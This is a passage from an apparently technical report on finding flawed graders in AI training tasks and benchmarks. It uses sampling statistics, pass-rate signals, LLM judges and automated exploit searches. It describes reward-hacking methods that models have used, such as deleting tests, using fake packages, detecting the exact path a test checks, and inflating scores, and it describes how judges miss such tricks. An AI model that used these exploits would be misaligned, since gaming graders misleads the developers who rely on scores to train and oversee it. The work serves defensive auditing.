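| ±2 points | 414 | 619 | 697 |
| ±1 point | 739 | 1,806 | 2,676 |

For a margin of 5 points, a set of 50,000 tasks needs only two more reviews than a set of 5,000. The number of tasks matters more at a margin of 1 point, where the sample would take up a large part of the smaller sets. Halving the margin takes about four times as many reviews before the finite population correction. If the developer used all 400 reviews on the random sample and still found 8 percent flawed, the interval would narrow from 4–15 percent to about 6–11 percent, but no reviews would be left for a targeted search. A developer with no idea of the flaw rate can plan for 50 percent, the rate that requires the largest sample. A margin of 5 points then takes about 357 reviews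 for 5,000 tasks.

### A sampled audit of fail verdicts

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, sampled fail verdicts to estimate how often graders wrongly fail agents that operate websites and desktop software. They gathered the published rollouts that graders had failed on five benchmarks and selected 158 by shuffling with a recorded seed. They used eight to calibrate the labelling rules and measured the error rate on the other 150. Of those 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3 percent) were wrong, with a Wilson interval of 10.4 to 22.0 percent. Sixteen of the 23 were false fails, and the other seven came from tasks that the agent could not have completed, such as a request for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

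The Wilson formula gives these intervals for the individual benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Fail verdicts audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Share wrong | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% | 10–29% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% | 5–32% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–14% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% | 10–42% |

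The audit's samples are too small to rank the benchmarks reliably. The overall figure of 15.3 percent also depends on the mix of benchmarks in the sample, because Dong and colleagues set a quota for each one. A sample drawn at unequal rates needs weights before it can represent all the failed rollouts.

Disagreement between labellers adds uncertainty that the Wilson interval leaves out. Two AI models labelled all 150 rollouts. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the reason for the failure. Only the models labelled the other 46. On the 104, the share judged wrong ranged from 7.7 percent for one of the models to 20.2 percent for one of the human groups. These rollouts were harder than average, but the spread is about as wide as the interval.

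The labels also depended on the available evidence. Without screenshots, one model found 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. A developer that keeps only text logs of its rollouts would probably measure a lower error rate for the same graders.

### What fail verdicts leave unknown

Every rollout in the sample had failed, so the audit could not find any false passes, as Dong and colleagues point out. For example, none of the 24 fail verdicts sampled from WorkArena was wrong, yet Abrich found a serious gap in its form grader. Abrich took correct runs and filled in one extra field that the task had not mentioned. When the grader ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 altered runs. Abrich planted these errors, so the result does not show how often agents make them.

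Vaghasiya and colleagues checked passes as well as fails. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, they disagreed with the grader on 11 of 112 attempts, of which 8 were false fails and 3 were false passes. In one false pass, a customer asked to return two orders and the agent transferred the customer to a human without processing the returns. The grader compared the final database with the expected one, found both unchanged, and passed the attempt. Across four benchmarks, 92 of 496 verdicts (18.5 percent) were wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues do not describe choosing attempts at random, so this rate may not hold for other attempts.

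A developer who samples only fail verdicts can't even estimate *b*, the rate in the J formula at which a grader rejects correct work. The 10.7 percent figure for false fails from Dong and colleagues is a share of fail verdicts, whereas *b* is a share of correct attempts. Suppose 700 of 1,000 attempts fail and 10.7 percent of those, or 75, were correct. If all 300 passes are also correct, there were 375 correct attempts and *b* is 20 percent. If only 100 attempts fail and all 900 passes are correct, the same 10.7 percent gives about 11 false fails among 911 correct attempts, and *b* is about 1 percent. To estimate J, the developer has to sample passes too.

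Published error rates often have different denominators. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, each task's contributors checked three rollouts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that 9 of the 168 rollouts (5.4 percent) were wrongly marked as failures. That rate can't be compared directly with the 15.3 percent in the computer-use audit, which is a share of fail verdicts rather than of all rollouts checked.

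### Rare flaws that do great harm

A flaw rate counts every flawed task equally, no matter how much damage each one does. Suppose ten of the 5,000 tasks share a grader that rewards a model for deleting the tests it was supposed to pass. A random sample of 100 tasks has an 82 percent chance of including none of the ten, and a sample of 400 has a 43 percent chance. A 95 percent chance of including at least one would require about 1,300 reviews, more than three times the developer's budget. It is unclear whether ten such tasks are enough to teach a model to delete tests, because Egashira and colleagues planted their errors in a grader that scored every task.

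Drawing rewarded rollouts instead of tasks improves the odds of including at least one of the ten tasks if the model has already learned the trick. If it passes those ten every time and the others 20 percent of the time, the ten supply about 1 percent of rewarded rollouts, and a sample of 100 such rollouts has a 37 percent chance of missing them all. Before the model has found the trick, the ten tasks may have ordinary pass rates, and drawing by reward would then give no advantage.

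## Choosing tasks from reward records and automated checks

After its random sample of 100, the developer with 5,000 tasks has 300 reviews left. It can use pass rates already recorded during training to help choose which tasks to review. Every task has a pass rate at every *checkpoint* (a copy of the model saved partway through training), and some pass rates are hard to explain if the grader works. The developer can also pay for automated checks, such as a second model that reads the rollouts or tries to cheat the grader. A suspicious pass rate or check result is a reason to review a task, but it doesn't prove that there is a flaw.

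### What unusual pass rates suggest

Passes on a task that experts thought nearly impossible suggest that the grader rewards bad work. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and the AI company Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. On an ordinary task, a pass may instead mean that the experts misjudged the difficulty or that the model remembers the answer, as GPT-5.2 apparently did on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI tested for memory by having GPT-5 question other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Given a short extract from one task description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix. A memorised answer is still correct, so passing it is not a grading error, but the model learns little from the task.

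A sudden jump in one task's pass rate can mean that the model has found a trick and training has reinforced it, or that the model has learned a missing skill, such as how to start a database the task needs. Some jumps are luck. If a task's true pass rate is 25 percent and the model makes eight attempts, the chance of six or more passes is about 0.4 percent. At each checkpoint, about 21 of 5,000 such tasks would do this well by chance. Rerunning a task costs far less than reviewing it and rules out most of these lucky jumps.

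When weaker models outscore stronger ones on a task, the grader may be rewarding something other than ability. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) gives an example from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. The prompt asks for a character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher. Weaker models can also outscore stronger ones on a sound task if it needs a skill in which they happen to be better.

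When strong models almost never pass a task, this suggests false fails. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a task that frontier models fail in every one of many attempts is most often broken. For example, some Terminal-Bench tasks asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests looked for it in one specific location. The task may also just be hard. A hidden requirement is more likely if the failed attempts all stop at the same test than if they fail in different ways.

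| Reward record | Suspected flaw | Innocent explanation | Cheap check before a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on a task thought nearly impossible | False pass | Memorised answer, or an easier task than experts thought | Ask the model for the fix without showing it the code |
| Sudden jump in pass rate | False pass | Real learning, or luck | Run the task again and compare old and new passes |
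| Weaker models beat stronger ones | Either | The task needs a different skill | Compare the answers that passed with those that failed |
| Strong models almost never pass | False fail | Plain difficulty | See whether failures stop at the same test |

A task that every rollout fails only wastes compute, but a task whose pass rate has jumped because of a trick trains the model to use that trick. If two such tasks seem equally likely to be flawed, the developer should therefore first review the one whose pass rate jumped.

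### OpenAI's audit of tasks that o3 failed

The largest published test of using model failure to find flawed tasks is OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and engineers found flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82. A second team rechecked any problem that an engineer reported.

Most of these flaws cause false fails. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required solution details that the prompt didn't specify, like the function name in the pylint task. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. One of these tasks comes from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed. A further 5.1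 percent of the audited tasks had other problems.

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500, which is a minimum because the 362 unreviewed tasks may contain flaws too. The 59.4 percent figure would apply to the whole benchmark only if tasks that o3 solves reliably were flawed just as often. That is unlikely for false fails, since a model can hardly keep passing a test that rejects correct work unless it has memorised what the test accepts. But false passes make a task easier, because its tests accept wrong solutions, so many tasks with this flaw would be among the unreviewed 362.

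The audit had no random sample for comparison, so it can't show how much selecting tasks by o3's failures helped. If 5 percent of the other 362 tasks were flawed, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 20 percent, and the audit would have found roughly three times as many flawed tasks as a random sample of the same size. If 30 percent were flawed, the overall rate would be 38 percent, and the audit would have found only about 1.5 times as many.

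An earlier audit by Brand and Denain (2025), *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, used a similar signal. They took the five best submissions to the benchmark's leaderboard and found 85 tasks that none of them had solved. They reviewed 40 of these tasks and judged 14 (35 percent) invalid. From this they estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the whole benchmark was flawed, which is lower than the minimum implied by OpenAI's later count.

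The Wilson intervals for the two audits are 22 to 50 percent and 51 to 67 percent, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Brand and Denain were strict because they wanted an upper bound. But OpenAI had at least six people review each task, and a single objection triggered a recheck. A signal's yield depends on how thoroughly people review the tasks it selects. To compare two signals, a developer has to give tasks from both to the same reviewers under the same rules.

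### Do models pass exploitable tasks more often?

A high pass rate would be a reason to review a task if models passed tasks with exploitable graders unusually often. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write wrong fixes that would pass each task's tests. In the version released in June 2026, it succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, pass rates on those 14 tasks were 14.14 percentage points higher than on other tasks of similar difficulty.

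The gap was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all the submissions were tested on the same 49 tasks. If the 14 hackable tasks happened to be easier for some unrelated reason, nearly all submissions would show the gap, and adding more submissions wouldn't rule that out. An interval based on differences between submissions shows how the result might change with other models, but not how it might change with other tasks, which could be a lot with only 14 tasks in one group.

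The version from November 2026 adds the missing test. Rajan repeatedly picked 14 of the 49 tasks at random, with the same mix of difficulty, and calculated the gap each time. About 8 percent of these random picks produced a gap as large as the original one. The revision also removes three of the 14 tasks from the hackable list because the attacker's only passing "exploits" on them were the correct fix, in two cases copied line for line. That leaves 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4 percent of the 49. The gap for those 11 is 7.6 points, and about a quarter of random picks produce a gap as large.

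The 49 tasks were not a random sample either. Rajan took the first 50 in the dataset and dropped one whose reference solution failed. That left 22 from astropy, an astronomy package, and 27 from Django, a framework for building websites. The full benchmark covers twelve projects. Django supplies nearly half of its tasks, according to Brand and Denain, but astropy is not among the five largest sources. The 22.4 percent rate therefore describes only these 49 tasks, and a confidence interval doesn't make it valid for the other 451.

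The rate also depends on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8 percent. With the list from the first run, the gap in pass rates grew to 28.6 points, far more than random sets of tasks produced. But the attacker can exploit a task only if it can write something that passes, and different models tend to be able to pass the same tasks. Rajan therefore repeated the comparison using random sets of tasks on which the attacker had been equally able to get a pass, whether with a right or a wrong solution. About 9 percent of these sets matched the gap, but only 1.4 percent did when Rajan combined the three runs. So models probably pass exploitable tasks somewhat more often, but the effect is too small for a high pass rate to be much use in choosing tasks.

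### Comparing many models on the same tasks

Test designers have long looked for bad exam questions by checking whether strong students do better on them than weak ones. Truong and colleagues applied this idea to benchmarks. They start from a *response matrix*, which has a row for each model and a column for each task, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In this invented example, the models run from strongest to weakest:

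| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Item-total correlation | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.78 | |

The *item-total correlation* in the last row measures how closely success on one task follows the total score:

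*r* = covariance(task result, total) / (standard deviation of task result × standard deviation of total)

Models that pass Task 3 have an average total of 3.7, and those that fail it average 2. For Task 5 the averages are reversed, so its correlation is negative. A reviewer should look at Task 5 first.

The *tetrachoric correlation* compares two tasks at a time. It assumes that each pass or fail reflects a hidden score on a continuous scale, that these scores follow bell curves, and that a model passes when its score is above some cutoff. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the two hidden scores that would produce the observed results. Suppose 80 models attempt two tasks. Ten pass both, 30 pass only the first, 30 pass only the second and ten fail both. The ordinary correlation between the results is −0.5, while the tetrachoric correlation is −0.71. To get one number for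 each task, Truong and colleagues average its tetrachoric correlations with all the others.

Negative values are suspect because of an assumption that people make whenever they rank models by average score, which is that the total tells them all they need to know about a model's ability. Truong and colleagues show that this leads to the *Rasch model*, a standard formula in test theory. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty *z*, then

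chance of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *z*)))

If the chance of passing rises with ability on every task, and results on different tasks are independent for models of equal ability, then any correlation between two tasks comes from differences in ability. Those differences move both pass rates in the same direction, so the correlation can be negative only by chance. A task with a clearly negative correlation therefore violates these assumptions. The cause could be a flaw in the task, but it could also be a second skill, if models that are good at it tend to be weak at everything else. A developer whose training set mixes coding, mathematics and office work should therefore calculate the correlations separately for each kind of task.

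Truong and colleagues tried this on nine benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exams and Thai-language tests. They ranked the questions in each by average tetrachoric correlation, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious. *Precision at k* is the share of the top *k* items in which reviewers confirm a flaw:

precision at *k* = confirmed flaws among the top *k* / *k*

On the best of the nine benchmarks, the experts confirmed 42 of the 50, a precision of 84 percent. In one typical flaw, the grader for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accepted $7 but rejected $7.00.

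Precision is informative only when compared with the rate of flaws among questions chosen without ranking. In a separate check of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, the researchers judged about 30 percent to be flawed, nearly all because of the grader. At that rate, a reviewer who took 50 questions from the benchmark without ranking them would find about 15 flaws, and even a ranking with 84 percent precision would find less than three times as many. Precision also doesn't measure how many flaws are further down the list. By an earlier and narrower definition, 88 of 997 questions in GSM8K were flawed, so even if every question in the top 50 had been flawed, 38 others would have been left out.

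Different statistics flagged different questions. When Truong and colleagues required three statistics to agree, reviewers found flaws faster at first but fewer overall than when any one statistic was enough. A developer who can review only a few tasks should start with those that several signals flag.

The method works better with more models and more variety among them. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. They had 40 to 91 models for each benchmark. By contrast, exam designers often have thousands of students, who differ more from one another than language models do.

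Item-total correlation misses some flaws however many models take part. If every model fails a task, there is no variation to correlate, so the developer has to find such tasks by their pass rate. If only 3 of 80 models pass, the correlation can't exceed about 0.43 when total scores follow a bell curve, even for a sound task. The method also misses graders that only capable models can exploit. In the impossible-benchmark experiment that NIST describes, more capable models generally cheated more. Their success on an exploitable task would correlate positively with their total scores, as it does on a good task.

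### When there is only one model

Few developers can afford to run 60 outside models on all their training tasks. A rollout of 100,000 tokens costs $1.50 at $15 per million tokens. Running each of 60 models once on each of 5,000 tasks would cost $450,000, while 400 hours of expert review at $150 an hour would cost $60,000.

The developer has checkpoints of its own model, but 60 checkpoints are much less informative than 60 models because the checkpoints share most of their training and therefore most of their habits. If the model always writes $7.00, a grader that accepts only $7 will reject every checkpoint's answer, and comparing checkpoints will not reveal the error. Truong and colleagues found that precision rose with the number of organisations behind the models, which suggests that it would be poor with only one. They did not test checkpoints, and none of their nine benchmarks consisted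 of long agent tasks.

Comparing a task's pass rate trend with those of other tasks during training is roughly equivalent to checking its item-total correlation. A task is suspicious if its pass rate falls while most others rise, because the grader may be rejecting something the model has learned to do. Alternatively, the model may have forgotten a skill or started exceeding a length limit. With eight rollouts, a pass rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 18 points, so a drop between two checkpoints is weak evidence of a real decline. Combining five neighbouring checkpoints gives 40 rollouts and reduces the error to 8 points, provided the true rate changes little between them.

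This comparison is bad at detecting false passes. A model that is learning to cheat on one task is usually learning real skills on others, so its pass rate rises on all of them and the exploited task looks normal. The developer has to look for an unusually steep rise and then read the rollouts from before and after it.

Tasks with no successes remain easy to find, and outside models can help explain them. If the developer's model fails every attempt at 200 of the 5,000 tasks, running two strong outside models eight times on each of those tasks would cost about $4,800. Tasks that all three models fail go to the top of the list of suspected false fails. If an outside model passes, its rollout will show whether it was more capable, remembered the answer or cheated.

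Nobody knows how well checkpoint patterns predict confirmed flaws in training tasks, but the developer can find out from its own reviews. Suppose the random sample found flaws in 8 percent of tasks. If steep rises don't predict flaws, reviewing 20 tasks with steep rises should turn up one or two flawed ones. There would still be about a 2 percent chance of finding five or more, assuming the 8 percent is exact.

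### Using a model to read tasks and rollouts

A model can read all 5,000 tasks and flag some for people to review. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 questions in GSM8K with their answer keys and some sample answers. It identified flawed questions with 98 percent precision. About 28 of the 30 or so flaws were grading errors such as the rejected $7.00, which are easy to recognise once a judge sees the answer next to the key. A grader that inspects the final state of a simulated office is harder to check.

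OpenAI's filter for SWE-Bench Pro worked similarly, using the prompts, the tests and models' attempts. Of the 286 tasks it flagged, the engineers upheld 249, and a researcher who worked from AI investigators' reports upheld 200. The filter's precision was 87 percent by the engineers' judgment and 70 percent by the researcher's. The engineers formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis, but they reviewed only flagged tasks, which may have made them more likely to find fault.

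The two groups disagreed most about tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for the AI-assisted review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks from the same benchmark. Lenient tests were the most common problem in that audit, and some barely checked the requested feature. A filter based on failed attempts will tend to miss such tasks, because attempts rarely fail these tests.

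A model can also read rollouts to look for cheating, and it does this well on short, clear problems. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives models chances to cheat at contest programming, a GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed no known cheating on unambiguous problems. However, many judges missed cheating on one problem that contained an incorrect test. Larger codebases are probably much harder for judges, according to *EvilGenie*.

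Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested judges on a harder distinction. An agent had to reconcile orders with delivery records, and the score it saw was the share of orders marked complete. It could inflate the score by dropping orders from the list or by marking unfinished ones complete, but it could also get a misleadingly high score through honest mistakes. Of 60 episodes, 14 contained an attempt to exploit the score, 35 were honest failures and nine were honest successes. (The other two contained a different trick and did not count.)

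With one prompt, a small Llama model caught 13 of the 14 exploit attempts but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. With another prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only four exploits. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught nine and raised one false alarm. Two simple rules written for the known tricks beat both models, catching all 14 with one false alarm. A developer who already knows a trick should write a rule for it and use the model only for tricks the developer hasn't seen.

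However, Gemini missed an unfamiliar trick. In scripted episodes, the agent raised its score by adding easy orders from outside the task. Gemini flagged none of the first five episodes or the 25 new ones, although it usually described the extra work correctly. It didn't connect that work to the inflated score, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score. The small Llama model flagged all 25 new episodes, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened. A developer can therefore ask the judge to describe what each rollout did that the task didn't require, and have a person decide whether it raised the score.

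Precision also falls when cheating is rare. Kezendirane's Gemini judge caught 64 percent of the exploits and falsely accused about 2.3 percent of the honest episodes. Exploits made up about a quarter of the episodes, so nine of its ten accusations were right. If only 1 percent of a developer's rollouts contained an exploit, the same judge's precision would be

(0.01 × 0.64) / (0.01 × 0.64 + 0.99 × 0.023) ≈ 22 percent

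Nearly four in five of the judge's flags would be false. This estimate is based on only 14 exploits and one false alarm, so the true share could be much higher or lower. Several flags on the same task are better evidence than one, unless the judge keeps making the same mistake.

A model's judgment is also a poor substitute for running the code. Rajan asked a model whether newly written tests would block particular exploits. Execution could check 61 of its yes answers, and 30 of those were wrong. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, splits the work more safely. Models read every rollout, and people then checked each finding by hand against the agent's commands, the instructions and the grader. A finding counted as an exploit attempt only if the agent had carried out the action and its commands showed the purpose. Eleven borderline cases went on a separate list. This procedure keeps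 false accusations out of the total, but people don't see the exploits that the models miss.

### Searching for exploits automatically

An automated search can find loopholes before the trained model does. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents type commands into a computer. The models could not see the graders' code. They succeeded on 409 tasks (22 percent), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0, according to an AI judge whose verdicts people audited. Some tasks had several unrelated loopholes. The models could pass one task with fake software packages, fake processes or fake programs, so blocking fake packages would have left the other two loopholes open.

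A successful attack is stronger evidence than an odd pass rate because anyone can rerun it, but it still needs checking against a correct solution. Rajan's attackers normally saw part of the reference solution, with instructions not to submit it. When Rajan withheld that part from Claude Sonnet 5.5, 31 percent of the passing "exploits" were the correct fix. The attacker sometimes gave these patches names such as "minimal true fix". For small bugs, the shortest code that passes the tests is often the right answer.

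A failed attack doesn't rule out that a stronger attacker would succeed. When a stronger model attacked the same 49 tasks, the share found hackable rose from 22 to 58 percent. Attackers also overlook some kinds of leniency. Rajan reports that an AI attack team passed none of 61 science tasks, but that altering the reference solutions' outputs exposed loose checks the attacks had missed. Because these attacks search only for wrong work that passes, they never find correct work that the grader fails.

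The developer must also consider whether its own model would use the loophole. On DeepSWE, Rajan's one-shot attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, but a model reviewer judged only 12 of 1,344 passing leaderboard patches to be wrong. Those patches came from models trying to solve the tasks, not to cheat, but training would reinforce a loophole once the model had found it by chance. Reviewers should therefore check exploits that resemble what the model already does before those that need elaborate forgery.

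Testing the rollouts that earned rewards can check for this directly. Rajan did so with data from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks whose successful rollouts had been used to train an agent. The check covered 873 tasks, with one passing solution per task whose text differed from the reference solution. For each task, a model wrote a short program that ran both solutions on the same inputs and compared the results. In 169 cases (19.4 percent), the results differed on an input that the task described. An AI reviewer then judged 60 of the 873 solutions (6.9 percent) to be wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded, and a second AI reviewer agreed on 56. One wrong fix detected the exact path that the test would check and skipped it. In 15 of the cases that the first reviewer considered harmless, the rewarded solution followed the prompt more closely than the reference did, which points to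 a different flaw in the task.

This is the closest published evidence to the developer's situation, although no person labelled any of the cases and the tasks came from only 12 of the collection's 123 projects. Writing the comparison programs cost $45.88 in model use, about five cents per task. At the same rates, 5,000 tasks would yield about 970 differences and 340 suspected wrong fixes. The suspected wrong fixes alone would slightly exceed the 300 reviews the developer has left. The method needs a passing rollout and a reference solution for each task, and it can't find loopholes the model hasn't used yet.

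### Asking the model to report loopholes

A model that notices a loophole during training may mention it in its reasoning, as GPT-5.2 did when it recalled the later release notes of the software it was fixing. Searching rollouts for such remarks takes little effort, but finding none is only weak evidence that a task has no loophole, because models differ greatly in how much they reveal. *OWE-Bench* therefore let stated reasoning support a finding but never required it.

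The developer could also give the model a tool for reporting flawed tasks and reward it for correct reports. The reward would have to be at least as large as the reward for exploiting the flaw, or the model would have little reason to report it. But without a strict check on reports, the model could learn to report every task. One possible check is to require each report to include two nearly identical wrong solutions, one that passes and one that fails, with an explanation of the difference. A reviewer could run both in minutes.

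Nobody seems to have published a trial of this scheme, so its precision is unknown. The developer could measure it with planted flaws, as with human reviewers. Reports on tasks that have withstood repeated attacks would show how often the model raises false alarms, and tasks with a known loophole would show how often it fails to report one. The scheme also trains the model to look for loopholes, a drawback the other signals don't have. The model might then exploit loopholes in settings where reporting them isn't rewarded.

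## Using similarity between tasks to direct review

A confirmed flaw can also help identify other tasks worth reviewing, because tasks in the same family often share it. If the developer's first 100 reviews find 8 flawed tasks, tasks related to those 8 are good candidates for some of the remaining 300 reviews. But 100 reviews of related tasks give less information about the whole training set than 100 reviews of unrelated ones.

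### Why flaws recur

The simplest cause is shared grader code. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, grades many answers with a few matching functions. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes a web-browsing agent, 176 tasks use a function that checks for a required phrase anywhere in the answer, and 45 use one that requires an exact match. The phrase check can pass a wrong answer that contains the phrase, and the exact match can fail a correct answer over a trivial difference in wording.

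A mistake in a template is also repeated in the tasks built from it. In one WebArena template, the agent must draft an email asking a shop owner for a coupon, with a different reason in each task. *AgentOccam* (2024) points out that the template doesn't specify whether the agent should submit the email, so all of these tasks are ambiguous in the same way.

People repeat mistakes too, especially with code that is easy to misuse. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studies recurring bugs in the Linux kernel. One reusable piece of code can fail when memory runs short, so any code that uses it should check the result. It is used in at least 197 places, and developers have added a missing check in 16 separate fixes. Tasks taken from one software project can inherit repeated mistakes like this through the project's tests. Each misuse has to be fixed separately, whereas a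 flaw inside a shared function only has to be fixed once.

Models that write graders tend to make characteristic errors. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues had one model, GLM-5.2, write graders inside eight agent programs. On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight sets of graders rejected more than half of the reference solutions, partly because a missing grader counted as a rejection. The official graders in their audit mostly made the opposite error, accepting incorrect solutions. On one engineering task, graders from three of the eight programs accepted a placeholder that gave the same answer to every input.

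### Grouping tasks into families

A program can group tasks exactly, by reading which grader function or template each one uses. It can also group them approximately with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model calculates from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. A clustering program then puts tasks with similar embeddings together. Every method makes two kinds of error:

| Grouped by | Wrongly grouped together | Relatives missed |
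|---|---|---|
| Grader function | Tasks that never trigger the function's flaw | Tasks with an edited copy of the function |
| Template | Variants whose details avoid the flaw | Other templates with the same mistake |
| Source, author or generating model | Most of the group, if the flaw was a single slip | Tasks from others who made the same mistake |
| Similar embeddings | Tasks on one subject with different graders | Tasks on different subjects with the same gap in grading |

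Broad groups such as source projects can also look more informative than they are. For example, Rajan's hackable tasks all came from two projects, but every task tested came from those same two, so the result doesn't show that their tasks are more hackable than those from other projects.

Even tasks that use exactly the same grader may not all show its flaws. Zhang and colleagues found that MCP-Atlas's shared AI judge rejected a correct paraphrase on only 47 of 500 tasks. A reviewer who tried a paraphrase on ten randomly chosen tasks would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no error.

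WorkArena's form grader varies more predictably. A script on the page raises a warning when the agent changes a field outside the task. Abrich ran the grader after every field entry and filled in one extra field last, just before submitting the form. The grader caught all 4 extra entries in drop-down menus but missed all 8 in text fields and fields that link to another record. This is probably because the browser reports a change to a text field only when the cursor leaves it. Here, that happened as the form was submitted, and the next page then erased the warning. A reviewer who had tested only drop-down menus would have thought the grader worked.

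Exact groups take almost no work to form, so the developer can start with them and then use embeddings to look for related tasks that those groups miss. It should embed prompts and grader code separately, because two tasks with unrelated prompts can have the same grader flaw. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well embedding clusters predict shared grader flaws.

### Searching for a known flaw

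After confirming a flaw, the reviewer writes it as a rule that someone else could check in another task. BugStone, a system built by Wu and colleagues, does this for software bugs. An AI model turns one bug fix into a rule, and a conventional program lists every place where the same code is used. The model then compares each place with the rule, and people check the ones it flags. For the code that can fail when memory runs short, the system examined 197 places and flagged 10, of which 4 were real violations. With 135 rules, it flagged 22,568 places in the kernel. People checked 400 of these and confirmed 246 (62 percent).

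A written rule made a large difference. In one test, Llama 4 had to label a piece of buggy code as buggy and its repaired version as safe. It got both right in 79.1 percent of pairs with the rule, 63.9 percent with only an example fix, and 17.3 percent with neither. Random guessing would score 25 percent. In this test, 92.2 percent of the model's alarms were correct, compared with 62 percent in the kernel, where buggy code is probably much rarer. Wu and colleagues tested the system on operating-system code, not on training tasks.

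They recommend that a rule state the cause of the bug, the missing safeguard, the resulting harm and where the rule applies. A rule that is too abstract flags too much, and one that is too detailed finds little beyond the original bug. AppWorld's duplicate payment request shows how both could happen. A search for graders that match requests by receiver would miss another flawed template, where the agent adds songs to a queue and the grader overlooks duplicates because it compares sets of songs. A search for every grader that doesn't count records would flag tasks where repetition is harmless, such as liking a song. A better rule is that the grader must check the number of new records if repeating the action stores another one.

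A program can often run the counterexample on every candidate. Abrich took the reference solutions for 48 AppWorld tasks, three from each of 16 templates, and repeated the last action that changes stored data. The graders passed 39 runs, but in 33 of them the repetition added no record. The other six were the three dinner tasks and the three song-queue tasks. A search based only on the graders' verdicts would have produced more than five doubtful matches for every confirmed flaw.

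The reviewer should then open a few tasks that match the rule and a few that it only just excludes. The rule is too broad if the matching tasks are sound, and too narrow if the excluded ones are flawed. In either case, the reviewer should rewrite it and search again, including outside the original family. In AppWorld, three other templates also stored an extra record when the action was repeated, but their tests rejected it. The reviewer can compare those tests with the flawed ones to see what a working check looks like.

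The last step is to repair the graders. With a count check added for each of the two templates, AppWorld's graders rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. They also passed 13 earlier agent runs that the original graders had passed. In one of those 13 runs, the agent had started playing music without being asked, which neither version detected, so the repair fixed only the flaw it was written for. For WorkArena, Abrich changed the grader to keep its warning outside the page. The new version rejected all 12 altered runs and passed all 12 correct ones.

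Repairing shared code can also spread a new error. To stop WebArena's graders from failing correct answers, *VisualAgentBench* (2024) replaced exact matches with a phrase search or a looser comparison. But according to *Surfer 2*, the phrase search accepts some wrong answers. Before changing a shared grader, the developer should collect correct and wrong attempts from each template that uses it and check that the new version grades them all correctly.

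### Many reviews in one family or one in each of many

Suppose the developer picks *k* families at random and reviews *m* tasks in each, for a total of *n* = *km* reviews. Each result is 1 for a flawed task or 0 for a sound one, with variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the results for two tasks in the same family, and assume that results from different families are independent. The variance of the total number of flawed tasks then has two parts. The *n* individual results contribute *n*σ², and the pairs within families contribute *km*(*m* − 1)ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the observed flaw rate:

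(*n*σ² + *km*(*m* − 1)ρσ²) / *n*² = (σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

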